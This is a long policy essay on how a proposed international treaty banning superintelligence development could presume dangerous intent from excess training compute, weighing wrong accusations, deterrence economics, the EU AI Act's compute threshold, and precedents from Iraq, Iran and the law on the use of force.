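An AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could allow large training runs "only for permitted purposes, and only with compute, data and methods consistent with those purposes". A developer would declare a purpose in advance, and inspectors would check whether the run matched it. A mismatch would make the run unlawful without any finding about superintelligence. Anyone who later alleged that the developer was seeking superintelligence could use the same facts as evidence.

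| Evidence | What would suggest a superintelligence project | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Far more than the declared product needs | Larger models often sell better |
| Data | Mostly records of AI research, with little that customers would use | The firm is building a research assistant |
| Training method | Models design and train their successors with little human supervision | Automation saves engineers' time |
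| Concealment | Front companies buy the chips, and staff delete the logs | The firm is hiding a commercial run from regulators |
| Staffing | Many researchers on self-improving AI, and nobody to sell or support a product | New firms often hire researchers first |

Compute is the easiest to measure but fits the "quantities" model badly. A waterworks needs only so much chlorine, but a chatbot has no natural upper limit on compute, because more can make it better and more valuable. The comparison works best for specialised systems, and even there the normal amount can change quickly. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021 to predict the shapes of proteins, took about 3×10^21 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24, over three hundred times as much. Inspectors who judged ESM3 by AlphaFold 2's compute would have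 wrongly suspected its developers of building something else.

Data and methods are closer to "types". If a firm declares that it is training a protein model, but inspectors find that the model is being trained on computer code and conversations, the declaration is false regardless of the FLOP count. General-purpose developers are harder to catch this way because they can plausibly want almost any data. Inspectors would also have to see material that firms guard closely, and the list of suspicious methods would need constant revision. For example, automated AI research might once have suggested a superintelligence project, but leading labs now use AI for a growing share of their ordinary research.

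Concealment is better evidence of knowledge than of purpose. A firm that buys chips through front companies and falsifies its electricity records almost certainly knows that it is breaking the rules. As in *Corfu Channel*, proving knowledge may be enough, provided the treaty treats a knowing breach as serious enough in itself. To infer purpose, the accuser would have to explain why the firm hid this particular training run, since a worldwide ban gives every illegal developer a reason to hide.

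Staff are probably the best source of evidence about purpose, because they know what they are working on and some may be willing to talk. Payrolls and job titles are limited evidence, but an engineer's description of the project's goals, if it matches the data and training code, could rule out explanations that no FLOP count can. A treaty that requires proof of purpose should therefore provide substantial funding to protect staff who talk to inspectors. Inspectors would also have to check what staff tell them, since the judges in The Hague did not accept the naval officer's account of the mines just because he had been at the port.

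## Wrong accusations and deterrence in numbers

Interviewing staff and reading training data take time. A presumption of dangerous intent would let a government skip that work and rely on the size of the training run. The rate of wrong accusations would depend on who exceeds the limit and why, which nobody can measure while no limit exists.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Most of these models were ordinary products, but Scher and colleagues also note that many AI labs openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, which is close to the treaty's definition of superintelligence. Under a ban, law-abiding companies would stop. The remaining developers would be those who broke it by mistake, firms hiding a commercial model, and serious superintelligence projects, in unknown proportions.

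### Breaking the limit by mistake

A team can exceed the training limit by miscounting FLOP. Under the draft treaty, the FLOP count is either the number of operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose a team trains in the faster 8-bit format and performs 1.8×10^24 operations. If it treats two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, it gets 9×10^23 and believes it is 10% under the 10^24 limit, when it is actually 80% over because every 8-bit operation counts in full.

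The draft also counts a large search for good training settings as a single training run if the search updates the model's parameters. A lab that tried forty settings at 3×10^20 FLOP each would have used 1.2×10^22 FLOP in total and needed approval, although none of its models came close to the threshold.

Rules differ on which compute counts towards a training threshold. European regulators include the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. MIRI's definition covers only computation that optimises a model's parameters, so it probably leaves this out. A developer that spends 8×10^23 FLOP on training and 4×10^23 on synthetic data would be over 10^24 by the European method and under it by MIRI's.

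Adapting an old model is another easy way to break the rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty bans further training of such a model above 10^23 FLOP, so a modification that uses ten times the treaty's limit could still count as minor in Europe.

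Some large models have narrow uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not count models trained with 10^24 FLOP to forecast weather, transcribe speech or play chess as general-purpose if they can do little else. A weather model slightly above that size would need an exception from MIRI's Technical Body. If a lab wrongly thought it had one, the treaty would treat its forecasters as seeking superintelligence.

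### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 H100s, each performing up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Together they perform at most 1.584×10^16 operations a second, and at that speed 10^22 FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds. Real training is slower because chips wait for data and for one another, so the table gives times at both full speed and 40% of it.

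| Training compute | At full speed | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of an old model) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for a new model) | 2 years | 5 years |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 2,500 years |

Scher and colleagues get the same figures, a week and two years, by assuming that training is done in 8-bit, which is twice as fast, and that the chips run at half of their full speed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The largest training runs since then have probably used more compute.

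A breach on a cluster this small is therefore poor evidence of an aim to build superintelligence. Someone with that aim would be unlikely to choose a machine that needs two years to reach a five-hundredth of the compute behind a 2025 chatbot. The exception is a cluster that secretly works with others. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could spread a large run over many smaller sites. About 25 of these clusters could finish the chatbot firm's run of 3×10^24 FLOP in three months if slow connections did not hold them back. Evidence of such coordination would be much more incriminating than the FLOP count.

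As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models within a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer using exactly 10^24 FLOP could in two years match a model that takes 9×10^24 today, and in less than six years match one that takes 5×10^26. Progress can also come in jumps, and the same research attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in compute to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. MIRI's draft bans research on better algorithms partly for this reason, but the ban would not work perfectly.

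The Technical Body could lower the thresholds to keep pace with the danger. If it cut them threefold each year, developers would need approval above about 1.1×10^21 FLOP after two years, an amount sixteen H100s could reach in under 20 hours. Many more students and small firms would then break the rule by accident, so breaking it would become weaker evidence of dangerous intent with each cut.

### A hundred detected breaches

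If inspectors detect 100 breaches and 20 of the developers are seeking superintelligence, an irrebuttable presumption labels all 100 developers as seeking it, 80 of them wrongly.

Now let the developers respond. Suppose that 90% of the innocent ones clear themselves, and that 10% of the guilty ones manage to do so as well. That leaves 8 innocent and 18 guilty developers, so 26 remain accused and the accusation is right about 69% of them. (Here "innocent" means only that a developer did not have the aim. All 100 broke the limit.)

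Drafters could also narrow the trigger to runs that the developer hid. If 18 of the 20 guilty developers and 20 of the 80 innocent ones hid their runs, the results are as follows, with fractions rounded.

| Presumption | Accused | Rightly | Wrongly | Guilty but not accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrebuttable, for any breach | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Rebuttable, for any breach | 26 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
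| Irrebuttable, for hidden runs | 38 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Rebuttable, for hidden runs | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the starting share of 20%. If only 5 of the 100 had the aim, the rebuttable presumption for any breach would leave about 14 accused, two-thirds of them wrongly. If 60 had it, the presumption would leave 58 accused, 54 of them rightly.

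How often innocent developers clear themselves is just as uncertain. Customs officers had granted no exceptions to the American presumption about goods from Xinjiang. If nobody can rebut a presumption in practice, the table's first row describes it better than the second.

The guilty are probably a smaller share of detected breaches than of all breaches, because careful superintelligence projects will hide better than labs that miscount and leave their logs in the open.

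Some detected breaches will be false alarms. Scher and Thiergart think it will probably be hard to tell from outside measurements, such as power use, what a determined government's chips are doing. A hypothetical test might catch 90% of illegal runs and wrongly flag 2% of lawful data centres. If 10 data centres out of 1,000 have carried out an illegal run, the test would flag 9 of them and about 20 lawful ones. If a fifth of the violators are seeking superintelligence, they account for fewer than 2 of the 29 flagged sites. A government that treated each flag as "credible evidence" of an illegal run, and then presumed that the run was aimed at superintelligence, would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

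### When is an accusation worth the risk?

Some wrong accusations may be worth accepting to avoid missing a real prohibited project. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to this kind of choice in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

Let p be the chance that a developer is seeking superintelligence. Let F be the cost of accusing a developer who isn't, and M the cost of failing to accuse one who is. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the better choice when p is above

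p* = F / (F + M).

If a false accusation and a missed project are equally bad, p* is 50%. If a false accusation is ten times worse, p* is about 91%. If a missed project is a thousand times worse, p* is about 0.1%.

The formula can also be used to compare the rebuttable and irrebuttable rules. In the example of 100 breaches, the irrebuttable rule wrongly accuses 72 more developers than the rebuttable one and catches 2 more guilty ones. It is better only if 2M exceeds 72F, meaning that missing a project is more than 36 times as bad as a false accusation. Someone who thinks a missed project could kill everyone will say this condition is obviously met.

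That reply would justify too many accusations. As M grows towards infinity, p* falls towards zero, and any chance of guilt justifies an accusation. A student with one gaming computer has some tiny chance of belonging to a superintelligence project, so the formula would justify accusing her too. Neither the FLOP count nor a treaty limit on it would matter any longer. Easterbrook's error-cost reasoning in antitrust has the same problem when the harm from one type of error has no upper limit.

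Part of the mistake is in how people estimate M, which should include only the harm that an accusation would prevent. When inspectors can stop the run and secure the model without deciding what the developer wanted, an accusation adds protection only if the developer would otherwise try again.

People who think a treaty is needed to prevent extinction must also count extinction in F, since a false accusation could break the treaty. Suppose a missed project has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction that an accusation would have prevented. Suppose also that a false accusation against a major power has a 1% chance of destroying the treaty, and that losing the treaty raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Each mistake then carries a one in a thousand chance of extinction, so the threshold is 50% however highly one values human survival.

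Different guesses would move the threshold towards zero or one. But because both a missed violation and a false accusation could lead to extinction, the argument has to be about probabilities and how governments respond to false accusations. A false accusation against one engineer would not break a treaty, so the same calculation gives her almost no protection. She needs a standard of proof that courts will not recalculate whenever the public is frightened.

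### Europe's presumption about capability

The EU's AI Act already includes a rebuttable presumption based on training compute. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

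The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, explains that companies allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends. In the notification, the company may argue that its model lacks such capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model passed the threshold, so a company that stops complying while it waits takes a risk.

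The Commission can also correct the opposite error by designating a model below the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company can ask for reconsideration after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

This presumption concerns what a model can do, not the developer's aim. The chatbot firm could respond with test results, and if the presumption were wrong, the firm would have to do some testing and paperwork. F is therefore small in the formula, so a presumption that is often wrong can still be sensible.

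The threshold has quickly become outdated, though. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed it within months and the Commission had not committed to a change.

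MIRI wants to keep models below a fixed level of danger, so its limit becomes too high as algorithms improve. The EU's presumption, by contrast, is meant to identify models comparable to the most advanced ones, so its threshold becomes too low as leading labs use more compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP used a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and may be far less advanced than the leading models.

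There is little experience so far of how companies rebut the presumption, and no decision on an attempted rebuttal appears to be public. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers only on 2 August 2026. Just before then, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission's AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and had yet to make its first decisions. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

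### What a presumption adds to the expected penalty

A presumption may also deter violations. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than they would lose through punishment. The expected punishment is roughly its severity multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a government can increase it by raising either.

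Suppose inspectors detect 30% of secret runs. A breach costs the developer $40 million, and a finding that it sought superintelligence adds $400 million. Assume that an accuser who must prove this aim succeeds against 40% of real superintelligence projects and, wrongly, against 5% of commercial firms. At the earlier rates for a rebuttable presumption, 90% of the projects and 10% of the firms fail to clear themselves. An irrebuttable presumption leads to a finding against all of them.

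| Expected penalty | Accuser proves the aim | Rebuttable presumption | Irrebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | $18 million | $24 million | $132 million |
| Superintelligence project | $60 million | $120 million | $132 million |

The rebuttable presumption doubles the superintelligence project's expected penalty but hardly changes the firm's. Making the presumption irrebuttable adds only another 10% to the project's expected penalty but multiplies the firm's by more than five.

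Supporters of a strict rule may want exactly that. With a basic fine of $40 million, only the irrebuttable presumption deters the chatbot firm if it expects to make $30 million from its secret run. Raising the basic fine to $100 million would also deter it, even if the accuser must prove the aim, because the firm's expected penalty would be $36 million. The firm would then stay within the limit without anyone having to presume that it wanted superintelligence.

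Better detection would have a similar effect. If inspectors found 60% of secret runs instead of 30%, the figures in the first column would double to $36 million and $120 million without any presumption. Research on crime suggests that better detection is the more reliable approach. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than of severe punishment. The evidence on certainty, he noted, is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught. A presumption does not change that chance, because it applies only after inspectors have found the run.

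Most of those studies concern street crime, whose perpetrators are often young and impulsive. A firm that plans a $12 million training run is more like Becker's calculating offender, so a larger penalty may influence it more than it would a street criminal. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional water pollution fine against an American pulp or paper mill cut violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills saw that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other nonmonetary penalties had no detectable effect.

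Even for firms, fines don't always deter. A start-up that has spent all its money on chips can't pay $440 million. A developer that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world economy, or to make it too powerful to punish, won't care about a fine due afterwards. Scher and colleagues rely partly on deterrence by denial, in which developers don't try because they expect someone to disable the chips before they finish. That depends on detecting and stopping training runs quickly, and a finding about the developer's purpose does little to help with either.

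### Small breaches and large ones

Under the irrebuttable presumption, both rows of the table show $132 million, so a firm that has already decided to break the limit has no reason to prefer building a chatbot to building superintelligence.

George Stigler, another economist, described this problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Penalties have to rise with the harm to give offenders a reason to choose the lesser offence. Economists call this marginal deterrence. In the table, the superintelligence project's expected penalty exceeds the firm's by $42 million when the accuser must prove the aim and by $96 million under the rebuttable presumption. The two penalties are equal under the irrebuttable presumption. A well-designed rebuttable presumption could therefore strengthen marginal deterrence.

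California's "three strikes" law of 1994 imposed at least 25 years in prison for almost any felony committed by someone with two earlier serious or violent ones. Radha Iyengar estimated in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) that the law cut offending among people facing a third strike by 28%. But the probability that they committed violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points, since a minor felony could now bring as long a sentence as a serious one. Some of those most likely to reoffend also appeared to move their crimes to neighbouring states. AI developers might similarly move to countries outside the treaty.

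MIRI's clause applies in full to the team that overshot to 1.1×10^24 FLOP, and the label does not get any worse if the team continues to 10^25. The draft is more flexible about consequences, because it requires Protective Actions to be proportionate and lets the Executive Council choose a milder response. But a team deciding whether to stop needs to know that stopping will help, and it cannot know what the Council will do.

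### Lawful research and confessions

Harsh penalties for accidents also discourage work that the treaty allows. A lab might have a lawful project worth $1 million, with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit by mistake. The lab keeps open records, so inspectors would certainly notice the mistake. With the penalties above, the lab's expected penalty is $600,000 if the accuser must prove the aim, $800,000 under the rebuttable presumption and $4.4 million under the irrebuttable one. The lab would give up the project only under the irrebuttable presumption.

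People who fear superintelligence may be glad if labs stay well below the limit, but the treaty could achieve that openly by setting a lower limit. Researchers would then also know what they may do.

Experience with dangerous pathogens suggests that strict rules don't necessarily drive researchers away. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), by Beatrice Dias and colleagues, found that publications on anthrax and Ebola increased after the United States tightened controls on such research in 2001 and 2002, helped by a large increase in funding. But authors left the field faster, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money. An AI treaty would probably not bring a similar surge of funding for the research it restricts.

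A presumption can also stop people from admitting mistakes. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) showed that a government can offer offenders who confess a penalty equal to or slightly below the one they would expect if they stayed silent. Deterrence stays about the same, and investigators save the cost of finding those who come forward.

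MIRI's draft requires a state that discovers an over-limit run to report and halt it, and allows the run to resume only with approval, but it does not exempt reported runs from the presumption. Under the irrebuttable version, a team that accidentally exceeds the limit faces an expected penalty of $132 million if it stays silent and a certain penalty of $440 million if it reports the run. Its best choice is therefore to delete the logs, which makes an innocent mistake look like a secret project.

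Exempting developers that report promptly would reverse the incentive. If such a developer paid $10 million and avoided the presumption, it would be far better off confessing than staying silent. A harsher presumption for everyone else would make reporting more attractive. The exemption would have to require the developer to stop the run and hand over the model, or a superintelligence project could finish its work and then confess.

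Companies and individuals respond to offers like this. In 1993 the U.S. Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation started. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that cartel discoveries rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the policy first exposing cartels and then discouraging new ones. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. A single AI developer has no such partners, but its staff could report it, and the draft protects staff who do.

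American aviation has a scheme that more closely fits the case of an accidental overshoot. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. The regulator forgoes some penalties to learn about mistakes before they kill people, and this trade-off makes sense for AI too.

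### How far this applies to governments

States respond to penalties differently from firms. A state's leaders choose whether to break a treaty, but sanctions fall mostly on the population. Leaders may gain support at home by defying foreigners, and a powerful state can retaliate. The dollar figures above are therefore of little use in predicting what China or the United States would do.

The argument about marginal deterrence does apply here. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A government has less reason to stop an illegal training run if it expects to be punished for seeking superintelligence even after stopping.

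Nuclear history offers some evidence that states respond to sanctions. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions often seem to fail because the countries that end up under them are mostly those with less to lose. Countries that depend on the United States avoid starting weapons programmes. This finding is less secure than those about paper mills, because there are few cases to study and governments rarely explain why they did not build a bomb.

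Under American law, conduct alone triggered some of these sanctions. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off American aid to any country that imported uranium enrichment equipment without accepting full international inspection, whatever it planned to do with the equipment. The United States stopped most aid to Pakistan on this ground in 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, and in 1981 Congress allowed the aid to resume because the United States needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. American officials did not have to prove Pakistan's intent to apply the rule, but they still had to be willing to enforce it.

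## Accusation, pretext and the use of force

A government cannot undo an airstrike it launched on a mistaken presumption the way Congress could restore Pakistan's aid. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. Both followed years of argument about materials that the suspected government could not or would not account for.

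### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and required it to give them up under international supervision. Iraq could not export oil freely until the Council agreed that it had complied, so any doubt about its compliance kept the restrictions in place.

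This was reasonable at the time. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. But in the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons, with poor records and no inspectors present, so it could not prove the destruction when it later told the truth about it.

Inspectors left just before the 1998 bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to make a complete declaration. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach". Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages and said it had no banned weapons.

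Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, described one of the gaps to the Council in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. On 5 February, U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had to disclose its weapons and that inspectors were not detectives. He estimated that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent. Nine days later, Blix returned to the 1,000 tonnes and warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March.

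The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country. In its 2004 report, known as the Duelfer report, it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions. Saddam Hussein had stayed ambiguous about his weapons mainly to deter Iran. He wanted to satisfy the inspectors enough to end the sanctions without showing Iran how weak he was.

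The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. Someone who presumed in 2003 that he wanted such weapons would have been right, but could still have badly overestimated the danger. An AI developer can likewise aim to build superintelligence without being close to succeeding.

### Iran's enriched uranium

In Iran's case, much of the suspicious material certainly existed. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the weapons-grade level of 90%. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned this could be enough for ten bombs, though he added that Iran did not necessarily have a bomb.

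On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution that found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors had concluded that three undeclared sites belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Board accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving inaccurate explanations, which it called "consistent with concealment efforts". It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it postponed its formal report to the Security Council.

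American intelligence agencies thought Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. In June, when a reporter reminded President Trump of her assessment, he said he didn't care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having a weapon.

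Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Supporters of the strikes can argue that waiting for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb would have been absurd. No other country without nuclear weapons was producing such material, and Iran had hidden earlier nuclear work. Its leader could have made the decision in private, and the final enrichment might have taken only weeks. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a legal defence of the later war, argues more generally that the "last effective opportunity" to prevent a nuclear attack may come before the attacker has a weapon.

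Opponents can answer that Iran had another plausible use for the uranium, which was to trade it for sanctions relief. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, three years after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal. Gabbard's assessment was consistent with that explanation. Inspectors were also still working in Iran, and were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The Associated Press reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

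The opponents have the better case on intent, because the accusers' own intelligence service disagreed with the accusation. The strikes clearly set back Iran's capability to enrich uranium, but they also ended the inspections that provided the best evidence of what Iran was doing. In November 2026 the United States, which had bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in complaining that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

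On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators had held nuclear talks in Geneva two days earlier (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, 2026, *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks*). Arms Control Today's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that a June peace agreement broke down after two weeks. American forces then struck Iranian military targets around the Strait of Hormuz for twelve days in July, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

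Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack. Refusing inspection after an air raid is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than refusing beforehand, because a bombed country has a good reason to hide whatever survived.

### Self-defence before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read that phrase literally. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after the British destroyed the steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A much smaller group would allow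 preventive force against threats that may develop later.

The former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane explains in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the United States accepts anticipatory self-defence but has never adopted the preventive theory as law. In 1981 it joined the Security Council in condemning Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, and said that a state's capacity to destroy another is not a sufficient reason to attack it. To justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it relied on Iraq's breach of the ceasefire resolution rather than on self-defence. Many governments rejected that argument too, because the Council had not authorised the invasion.

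The United States changed its justification for the 2026 war with Iran. In March it told the Security Council that Iran posed an imminent threat. In the April statement, the State Department said it did not rely on imminence, because the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran. The "last effective opportunity" argument appeared only in a footnote. Finucane replies in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* that an existing conflict does not remove the need to show an armed attack or an imminent one.

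That argument offers the best legal justification for MIRI's draft, in which Article XII invokes Article 51 and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". If a finished superintelligence could not be stopped, the last chance to act would come during training or earlier. But the presumption concerns only the developer's intent, so it would not establish that this moment had arrived. By 2025, developers had already trained dozens of models at least as large as the chatbot firm's, and none had attacked a country. Even if the firm did build a superintelligence that killed people against the firm's wishes, it would be hard to call the accident an armed attack by the firm's government.

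International judges also put the burden of proof on the state that used force. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States said it was responding to a missile that hit one ship and a mine that damaged another. The Court required it to prove that Iran was responsible, found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected its claim of self-defence. A government that bombed the chatbot firm's data centre and relied on the presumption would have much less evidence than the United States had.

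### What a treaty can authorise

States can consent by treaty to acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Parties to MIRI's draft would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it, which could be read as consent to strikes on their own territory. However, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under other treaties, and many lawyers think a government can withdraw its consent before a strike.

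The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows how badly such consent can work. In it, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved the right "to take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Cyprus has long argued that the treaty could not authorise force. MIRI's draft bans permanent occupation, but the Treaty of Guarantee also allowed action only to restore the previous order, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus.

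Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. The United States and China could promise each other not to object if one of them bombed an illegal data centre in a non-party, but their promise would not make the bombing lawful. The presumption could not bind that country or an international court hearing its complaint.

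The Security Council could bind all states, as it did in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required them to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. If the United States and China agreed on a training limit, they could ask the Council to impose it worldwide and to decide case by case whether to authorise force. Britain, France and Russia could each veto the request. MIRI's drafters would probably find this too slow, but the accusers would at least have to persuade some governments that did not already agree with them.

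### Who could be found in violation

Scher and colleagues start their Executive Council with the United States and China to reflect "geopolitical realities". The Council needs consensus both to order a challenge inspection and to find a violation, so an accused member can block either one.

| Accused party | Who must agree | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | Both, including the accused | No inspection and no finding |
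| A close ally of either | Both, including the ally's protector | A finding only if the protector abandons its ally |
| A state with no such protector | Both, and neither has much reason to refuse | A finding whenever the two powers want one |

The two powers also decide which large training runs are authorised, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the Chinese inspector turns down a British lab and the lab trains its model anyway, the run is unauthorised and, on the wide reading of "limits", the lab is presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The inspector might have refused because the model is dangerous, or to protect a Chinese company that sells a competing one.

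Requiring consensus can also block well-founded accusations. Under MIRI's rule, China alone could have stopped the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding against Iran. Nineteen members voted for the finding, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*).

The same rule would be a decent safeguard against pretexts if the Council had to approve Protective Actions, because an accusation that both the United States and China believe is more credible than one that only the United States believes. But any party may act on its own judgment, without waiting for the Council. In theory, Brazil could bomb a data centre in Texas, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. In practice, only a few militaries could use this power, mostly against countries too weak to hit back.

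Negotiators could require the Council's consent before anyone attacks a third country. This would prevent the United States or China from acting alone on a false accusation, but it would not protect a small state that both wanted to shut out of the AI business. It also would not stop either of them from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would say that neither country would join a treaty under which the other could outvote it, and this is almost certainly true.

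### Secret sources and false evidence

Governments usually learn about hidden weapons programmes from spies, intercepted messages and defectors, and they are reluctant to reveal these sources. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China all the information the Technical Body receives, but would not require them to share their own intelligence. Smaller parties would often have to decide whether to support an attack without seeing the evidence.

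Some of the evidence about Iraq was invented. Powell told the Security Council about mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. The IAEA also found in March 2003 that letters about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forged.

The draft commits parties to offering asylum or similar protection to people who report violations. This is sensible because genuine witnesses need protection, but it will also attract fabricators like Curveball. Financial rewards have the same effect. The Associated Press reports that the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, which is a strong incentive to invent information as well as to disclose it.

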